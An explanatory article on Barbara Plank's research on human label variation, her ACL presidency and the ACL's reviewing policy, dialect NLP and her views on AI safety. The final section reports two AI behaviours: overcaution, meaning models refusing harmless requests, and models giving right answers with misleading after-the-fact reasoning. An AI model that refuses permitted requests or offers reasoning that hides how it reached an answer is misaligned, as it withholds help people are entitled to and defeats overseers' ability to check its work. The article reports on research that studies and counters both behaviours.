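Plank argues that a ground truth makes sense for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether an image contains a bird, but that it often fails for language. When someone is asked whether everything is all right and answers that they are just mad at their agent, people can reasonably differ on whether that means yes or no. Plank calls such plausible differences human label variation. She avoids "disagreement" because the word implies that the two views cannot both be right. Her term excludes slips of attention and other annotation errors.

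Plank's first recommendation is that researchers release every annotator's labels, even if only for part of the data, and document how they collected them. Most projects publish only the majority label, so nobody can later recover what the other annotators thought. She also published a list of datasets that already include each annotator's labels.

She divides modelling methods into those that remove the variation and those that use it. The first group takes a majority vote or throws out items on which people disagree, which wastes data. The second group trains on all the labels, either alone or together with the majority label, as in her work with Fornaciari and Uma. She hypothesizes that richer labels could make up for fewer examples. Researchers had not yet compared the methods thoroughly, and it was unclear which suited which task.

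Plank's sharpest criticism of evaluation is that even papers proposing ways to learn from variation mostly tested their models against a single correct answer. Her work on calibration with Joris Baan and colleagues showed that this can penalise a model for representing people's views accurately. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose that for each of 100 items, 60% of people choose one label and 40% choose another. A model that gives those labels probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 matches people's choices exactly. But if the majority label counts as the truth, the model is right on all 100 items with only 60% confidence, so it scores as badly underconfident on the usual measure.

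### How much of it is error?

Much disagreement may simply be error. Plank's paper calls separating error from genuine disagreement an open problem, and one of the lab's studies shows that the share of errors can be large. In *Different Tastes of Entities*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) examined names of people, places and organisations that annotators had labelled differently, and assigned each disagreement to a cause.

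| Cause | English (200 cases) | Danish (118 cases) | Bavarian (64 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous text | 9.5% | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Different guidelines | 80.0% | 52.5% | 17.2% |
| Annotator error | 10.5% | 41.5% | 67.2% |

The English and Danish cases came from successive versions of published datasets, whose editors had already corrected many mistakes. The Bavarian data was new and, as is more common, two people had labelled it independently. Two thirds of their disagreements were errors. The English guidelines would have accepted some of these, such as the choice between organisation and place for a supermarket that someone is going to. Even so, ambiguity explained only a small part of the disagreement in all three languages.

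The lab's main answer to the objection is *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a dataset for natural language inference (NLI). The task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Annotators explained their labels and later judged the explanations. The paper won an outstanding paper award at ACL 2024.

In the first round, four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences. They could choose several labels for a pair but had to justify each in one sentence, which produced 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each pair, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each made sense for its label. A label counts as a valid variant if at least one person who gave it still accepts their own explanation, and as an error otherwise.

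In one example, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives no maximum price. One chose contradiction and one entailment, but both rejected their own explanations in the second round. This left neutral as the only valid label, even though two of the other three annotators had accepted the explanation for contradiction.

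The number of errors depends a good deal on who judges the labels. The annotators had given the 500 pairs 878 labels, counting each distinct label once per pair. When they later judged their own labels, they rejected 129 (15%) as errors. If each label had needed approval from at least two of the other three annotators, 236 (27%) would have failed. Relying on annotators to judge their own labels may miss mistakes that they stand by, and it may count sound labels as errors if they give them up after reading colleagues' arguments.

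Some variation in the labels remained under both tests. The average number of labels per pair fell from 1.76 to 1.50 after the annotators had judged their own work, and to 1.28 after they had judged each other's. These figures show that a dataset can contain many errors and many valid variants, but not how common either is in NLI data generally, because the sentence pairs came from a collection chosen for disagreement.

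### Finding the errors automatically

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether automated methods could find the 129 errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. Average precision measures the quality of the whole ranking, and a perfect ranking scores 100.

| Method | Average precision | Errors among the 100 most suspicious labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | 14.7 |
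| Metadata Archaeology | 17.7 | 18.3 |
| Datamaps | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.6 | 21 |
| GPT-4 | 31.3 | 46 |
| Votes of 100 crowd workers | 32.5 | 35 |
| Votes of the four annotators | 40.8 | 42 |
| Approval by the other annotators | 46.5 | 47 |

Datamaps trains a small model on the labels and records the probability it assigns to each one during training. A label that keeps getting a low probability is suspicious. Metadata Archaeology uses the same information but also learns from examples of known errors. Both did poorly, often flagging labels on pairs that had neither errors nor several valid answers.

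GPT-4, a model from 2023, found almost as many errors in its top 100 as the human annotators did. It had an advantage over the two training-based methods because it could use the explanations. The best ranking sorted labels by how many of the four annotators had chosen them and broke ties with Datamaps, an inexpensive method that was weak on its own. This combination had an average precision of 50.4.

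*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses VariErr in a statistical model of labelling because its two rounds provide repeated judgements by the same people, which help to separate an item's difficulty from lasting differences between annotators.

### Can a model estimate the spread of answers?

Collecting many labels takes a lot of time. Each VariErr annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, and labeling the 500 sentence pairs took about 164 hours across all annotators. An earlier NLI dataset, ChaosNLI, collected 100 labels for each item to see how opinions were distributed.

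The lab tested whether an LLM could estimate that distribution from a few annotators who explain their choices. In *Seeing the Big through the Small* (2024), adding these explanations to the prompt brought the model's estimates closer to the ChaosNLI distributions. But closeness was a poor measure of their quality, because estimates at a similar distance from the human distribution could have very different shapes, and models trained on them behaved differently.

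For example, if people's answers are split (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) between three labels, estimates of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) are equally far from that split by the variational distance Plank used in 2011. The first overstates the majority, while the second makes the item look almost undecided.

Explanations are expensive to collect from people, so Beiduo Chen, Peng, Korhonen and Plank next had LLMs write them. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) reports that when the model also received a few human labels, generated explanations worked about as well as human ones, including on datasets for which no human explanations existed. The method considerably lowers the cost of annotation, but people still have to provide those labels.

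Other studies from the lab and its partners, summarised by MCML, give reasons to keep people involved. A comparison of 11 LLMs with human judgements on 20 datasets found that each model matched people well on some datasets and badly on others. When researchers asked models to imitate German voters, the answers matched supporters of the Greens and the Left best and supporters of the right-wing AfD worst. Both studies are from 2025 and tested models that newer ones have since replaced.

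### From label variation to preference learning

LLMs also changed the role of labels, because developers now often give a model instructions and a few examples instead of training it on thousands of labelled texts. But people's judgements still shape these models through preference learning, which trains a model on people's choices between two outputs. If people differ for good reasons, training on a single preferred answer raises the same problem as a single ground truth. The progress report on CORDIS therefore names preference learning, model uncertainty and evaluation as the areas where human disagreement now matters most. It links them to "pluralism", the aim of building language models that can take several human perspectives into account. The lab has also worked on the problem of models refusing harmless requests.

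In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) experimented with preference learning, training models to imitate individual annotators. MCML (2026) lists the paper as an oral presentation at EMNLP, a major NLP conference, in Budapest in October 2026.

The team first checked whether annotators had recognisable habits. They used VariErr and a second dataset in which four people scored pairs of questions or sentences from −5 to 5 for similarity in meaning and explained their scores. A classifier predicted which of the four VariErr annotators had written a given label and explanation. Using numerical representations of the full text, it was right 41.9% of the time, against 25% by chance. The representations mostly reflected what the sentences were about.

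Chen and colleagues then removed the part of each representation that pointed in the same direction as the sentence pair's representation, which raised accuracy to 56.5%. When they averaged 50 annotations by the same person, accuracy reached 96.4%. Averaging cancels out the subjects of the individual sentences and leaves the annotator's habits, such as writing long explanations or using words like "might".

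To imitate the annotators, they first fine-tuned the language model by training a separate small add-on for each annotator on that person's labels and explanations. They then added a second stage, cross-annotator preference optimization (CAPO), which trained the model to prefer the imitated annotator's answer over another annotator's answer to the same item. In VariErr both answers had the same label, so the model had to learn from the explanations.

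For an answer z, let r(z) be the change in its log-probability since the end of fine-tuning. With z⁺ for the target annotator's answer and z⁻ for the other person's, CAPO minimises

L = −log σ(β [r(z⁺) − r(z⁻)])

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. At the start both changes are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training raises the first log-probability by 0.5 and lowers the second by 0.5, the loss with β = 1 falls to about 0.31. Preference learning normally treats the second answer as worse. Here it is equally valid and merely belongs to someone else.

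The table gives the results for Qwen3, a model with four billion parameters.

| Method | Correct label, VariErr | Group recognition, VariErr | Single-answer recognition, VariErr | Single-answer recognition, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's number only | 47.2% | 23.9% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Profile and 50 examples in the prompt | 54.5% | 49.4% | 28.2% | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 63.8% | 84.5% | 30.0% | 51.2% |
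| CAPO | 62.7% | 86.7% | 32.8% | 56.0% |

Group recognition is the average probability that a classifier assigned to the intended annotator when given many outputs together. For single answers, another LLM took each output and picked the most similar of the four human answers to the same item.

Most of the improvement on VariErr came from fine-tuning. CAPO raised recognition by another two or three points but lowered label accuracy by one. Gains with a second model, Llama 3.2, were similarly small. Single VariErr answers remained hard to attribute, with 32.8% attributed correctly against 25% by chance. However, two people who compared 50 outputs ranked CAPO first, fine-tuning second and prompting last. The team used a group classifier to choose which version of each CAPO model to keep, which may have helped CAPO's group score. The LLM's verdicts played no part in that choice.

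The study covers only eight annotators, all working in English, each with hundreds of annotations to learn from. A new annotator with only a few examples would be much harder to imitate. Each person needs a separate add-on, and a shared one distinguished the annotators far less well. Much larger models came closer to the trained ones with prompting alone, especially in choosing the right label, but they did not imitate individuals consistently better.

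It is also uncertain how much the models learned about reasoning and how much about writing style. Some outputs were easier to recognise than the annotator's own text, which suggests that the models exaggerate a person's habits. Chen and colleagues say that such models should require the annotators' consent, and that nobody should use them to infer private characteristics or to replace human judgement in high-stakes decisions.

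## Leading the ACL, honours and public views, 2023 to 2026

Plank became president of the ACL in 2026, after two years in the offices that lead to the presidency. The society publishes two journals, holds a conference every summer and has chapters for Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific. Conference papers are the main form of publication in NLP, so the ACL's reviewing rules affect most people in the field.

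### From vice-president-elect to president

Each year the members elect a vice-president-elect, who becomes vice-president a year later and president the year after that. TU Darmstadt's *Prof. Dr. Iryna Gurevych elected as future president (2023) of the Association* (2020) describes this sequence for an earlier president, whose duties included leading decisions about conferences and managing debates in the community.

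Plank was the ACL's publicity director from July 2019 to 2022. On 9 November 2023 the ACL's secretary, Shiqi Zhao (2023), announced that members had elected her vice-president-elect, with a term starting on 1 January 2024. She succeeded Chengqing Zong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as president, and Luke Zettlemoyer of the University of Washington is due to succeed her. The ACL lists fourteen other people on the 2026 executive committee, including the heads of the regional chapters and Raffaella Bernardi of the university in Bolzano.

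### More papers than reviewers could handle

The main problem in Plank's year as president has been the number of papers submitted. Authors send them to ACL Rolling Review (ARR), a shared reviewing service with several deadlines a year. Reviewers assess each paper, and an area chair summarizes their reviews. The authors can then submit the paper and its reviews to a conference, which decides whether to accept it.

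ACL Rolling Review's explanatory letter (2026) of 20 June compares two of the year's cycles.

| | January 2026 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers submitted | 10,518 | 17,087 | +62% |
| Reviewers | 8,633 | 10,636 | +23% |
| Area chairs | 1,415 | 1,424 | +1% |
| Papers per area chair | 7.4 | 12.0 | +61% |

The organisers responded by lowering the qualifications required of reviewers and assigning more reviews to authors who had submitted several papers. Many authors were upset, especially those who had asked for a light load on a form that turned out to cover only voluntary reviewing. In the letter, the organisers apologised for the late warning and conceded that the extra work might make the reviews worse. They let authors withdraw papers without the usual penalty.

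Two weeks later the ACL met in San Diego, where Plank gave the presidential address on 6 July. In preparation, she had asked members through an ACL notice (2026) to fill in a short survey. Other speakers also discussed the field's rapid growth. According to Language Log's *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote*, Philip Resnik of the University of Maryland spoke of a "success catastrophe" because the commercial success of language models had thrown the research community off balance. Yue Zhang of Westlake University wrote in his abstract for the ACL that it had grown more than thirtyfold in two decades. He attributed this largely to the rise of research on LLMs and to AI speeding up research itself.

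### The September reviewing policy

The ACL's Peer Review Standing Committee drafted new rules, and the executive committee approved them. ARR published them in September as the *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), and they first applied to papers due on 12 October. ARR now reviews only as many papers as its reviewers can handle.

A paper is guaranteed a review only if its authors name a qualified person who agrees to serve as a reviewer or chair in that cycle. This person is usually an author but can be someone else who knows the paper. They must register within 48 hours of the deadline and vouch that the paper is ready for consideration at a leading conference. One person can cover at most two papers, in return for up to ten reviews. If authors name the same person on three papers, ARR picks two at random and moves the third to a lottery.

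The lottery also includes papers submitted without a reviewer, and it allocates the remaining review capacity. Suppose ARR receives 1,000 papers, 700 of them with a reviewer, and can handle 800. It reviews those 700, draws 100 of the other 300, and rejects the remaining 200 unread.

No author may submit more than 20 papers per cycle, or more than five as first or joint first author. A reviewer who drops out in an emergency must find a substitute, or ARR rejects the papers they were reviewing and any they co-wrote. People who repeatedly endorse spam face penalties.

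The rules could shut out newcomers, who are rarely qualified to review and may know nobody who is. Some people asked for one exempt submission for each new member. The committee replied that this would not reduce the load enough. About 38% of the May papers had come without a reviewer, and most of their authors had submitted only one paper. The committee added that the lottery still gives newcomers a way in and that more volunteers would mean more places. ARR had already widened its criteria for reviewers in August, and the committee proposed matching newcomers with mentors.

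The committee's reply gave reasons why a free paper for everyone would bring back much of the overload, but the disadvantage remains. An experienced group can supply its own reviewers, while a student working alone needs a willing outsider or luck in the draw. Revised papers also need a reviewer again. The committee added that 38% of the May papers came from authors with no available publication record and that some submissions were plain spam. But a missing record is little indication of a paper's quality, since every researcher starts without one. In June the organisers had themselves blamed an excess of "good-faith" papers.

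ARR is also trying to improve the reviews themselves by testing REVAS, with the ACL executive's support. The program checks draft reviews for faults such as vagueness or dismissing a method as too simple, but does not propose any content. In a first trial in March 2026, it flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews, and the reviews scored better after reviewers edited them. However, REVAS itself produced those scores, so the trial could not show whether the papers' authors would have found the edited reviews more useful.

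### Honours and advisory roles

ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, made Plank a Scholar in 2020 and a Fellow in 2024. According to her CV, she has sat since 2023 on the scientific advisory boards of Integreat, a Norwegian centre for machine learning, and ADAPT, an Irish centre for digital content technology. She chaired the committee that chose the best paper at the 2024 conference of the ACL's European chapter.

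Besides the ACL award for VariErr, Plank received a 2025 Imminent Research Grant for work on language data. MCML also reports an award at EMNLP 2025 for LiTEx, a system for classifying the different explanations people give for the same NLI label.

### On chatbots and the people who use them

In LMU's *ChatGPT is the start of a new NLP era* (February 2023), Plank called ChatGPT, released less than three months earlier, the beginning of a new era. She pointed out that a similar model had existed for a year and that both had required a great deal of human labelling. When she asked ChatGPT how to get from Munich to Venice without crossing the Alps, it suggested driving or taking the train, or flying, which it said would avoid the Alps "as well". Plank found the answer coherent at first glance but thought it missed the point of the question. She expected chatbots to become more accurate and to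 name their sources, as they now often do.

She also said that people and machines would have to work together. In April she told LMU that people "can solve problems much better in conjunction with machines" and that machines learn alongside people. In an example from the interview, much like the one in her 2022 paper, someone who answers a dinner invitation with "I'm tired" may mean no. Current chatbots handle that reply easily. Plank estimated that NLP covered at most 1% of the world's 7,000 languages and saw great potential for language technology to help preserve the others.

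That spring the Bavarian parliament decided to hold an expert hearing on the opportunities and risks of systems such as ChatGPT for universities and research, according to the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anhörung* (2023). Plank's CV lists her as an invited expert for 23 June. In October she said in LMU's *AI language models* (2023) that AI text was becoming harder to distinguish from human writing, though inconsistencies and invented facts could still reveal it.

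### Variation and trust

Plank gave a keynote, *Are LLMs Narrowing Our Horizon?*, at the ACL conference in Bangkok on 14 August 2024. In her abstract on ACL's *Keynotes* page, she credits LLMs with "immense potential" but argues that they have made NLP research more uniform. She proposes more variation in the language that models receive, the answers they learn from and the research itself. She argues that this would lead to more innovation and, in turn, more trust.

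She expanded the talk into a short position paper, *Human-centered LLMs for Inclusive Language Technology*, for a conference in Kraków in September 2025. It takes its definition of trust from David Hays, who wrote in 1979 that trust comes from knowing where something originates and what it can do. Plank argues that people often know neither about an LLM. If they knew both, they could choose the model best suited to each task. Until then, a model should at least flag answers that may be wrong and questions that have several plausible readings.

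In her view, test scores are a poor substitute for that knowledge. Small changes to the wording of a prompt can change a model's performance considerably. Many multiple-choice tests use only the letter with the highest probability of starting the model's answer. That letter may be B even when the full answer the model writes is C. Even when the final answer is right, the reasoning behind it may be faulty.

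The paper cites studies for each of these faults, most of them on models that are now old. It does not measure whether NLP research has become more uniform, and the link between more varied research and more trust is also untested. Plank proposes that researchers work with other disciplines and keep asking whether people need and want the technology, as her group did in its survey of dialect speakers.

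In a statement for LMU's Open Science Center, Plank wrote that "sharing is caring" and that public data, code and papers had helped turn NLP from a small area into a central field of AI research. Her 2022 advice to publish every annotator's labels follows the same principle of openness.

### The case for dialects

On 12 March 2026, Plank spoke to about 40 students and researchers in Mannheim about building linguistic diversity into data, models and evaluation (University of Mannheim, *Prof. Dr. Barbara Plank holds MCDS Distinguished Lecture in FSS 2026*, 2026). In *Beyond the Standard* (Plank, 2026), a talk at a workshop in Mallorca on 16 May, she objected to treating dialects as "edge cases". She said that variation is the norm in language, but that NLP usually treats it as noise.

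The talk covered one reason why language models perform poorly on dialects. A model splits text into pieces, and a slight change in spelling can change the split, so a word that stays whole in Standard German may break into several fragments in a dialect spelling. One remedy is to alter random characters in the standard-language training text so that the model is trained on similar fragments. In tests by Plank's group, part-of-speech tagging was most accurate when the training text and the dialect text had similar shares of split words.

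Another remedy is to give the model an image of the text, which avoids splitting words. A German model of this kind did well on dialect grammar and on recognising what a user wants, but less well on identifying topics. Plank concluded that no method was best overall.

Measuring progress is also difficult. When her group tested converting dialect speech into Standard German text, automatic scores correlated only moderately with human judgements (0.48 to 0.59, ignoring the sign). These scores are based on comparing the output with one reference text, so they can count valid alternatives as wrong.

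In September 2026 Plank argued for better dialect recognition on Tagesschau, the main news programme of German public television. According to MCML's *Barbara Plank Featured in Tagesschau on AI and Bavarian Dialects* (2026), she said it would help with navigation and voice assistants, and with more critical uses such as talking to doctors.

### AI safety

In the 2025 paper, Plank treats safety mainly as a question of how precisely a model can recognise harmful requests. She considers safeguards important but criticises models that block harmless requests. For example, someone who asks how to kill a frozen computer program should get an answer despite the word "kill". She writes that models must become "safer for the right reasons". To reduce refusals of harmless requests, she recommends a method she developed with Xinpeng Wang and others, which removes a single direction in a model's internal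 representations. The model otherwise performs about as well as before and runs no more slowly.

She also supports pluralistic alignment, the "pluralism" listed as an aim in DIALECT's progress report. The paper leaves open what a system should do when people's views conflict and it can take only one action. Plank takes no position in it on catastrophic risk or regulation.

In May 2026 MCML presented work by Wang and Plank on models that give a right answer with misleading reasoning, comparing them to a student who already knows the solution and works backwards to justify it. The research bears on AI safety because it implies that people cannot rely on such a model's written reasoning to check how it reached an answer. People with very different views on the dangers of AI could accept that implication.
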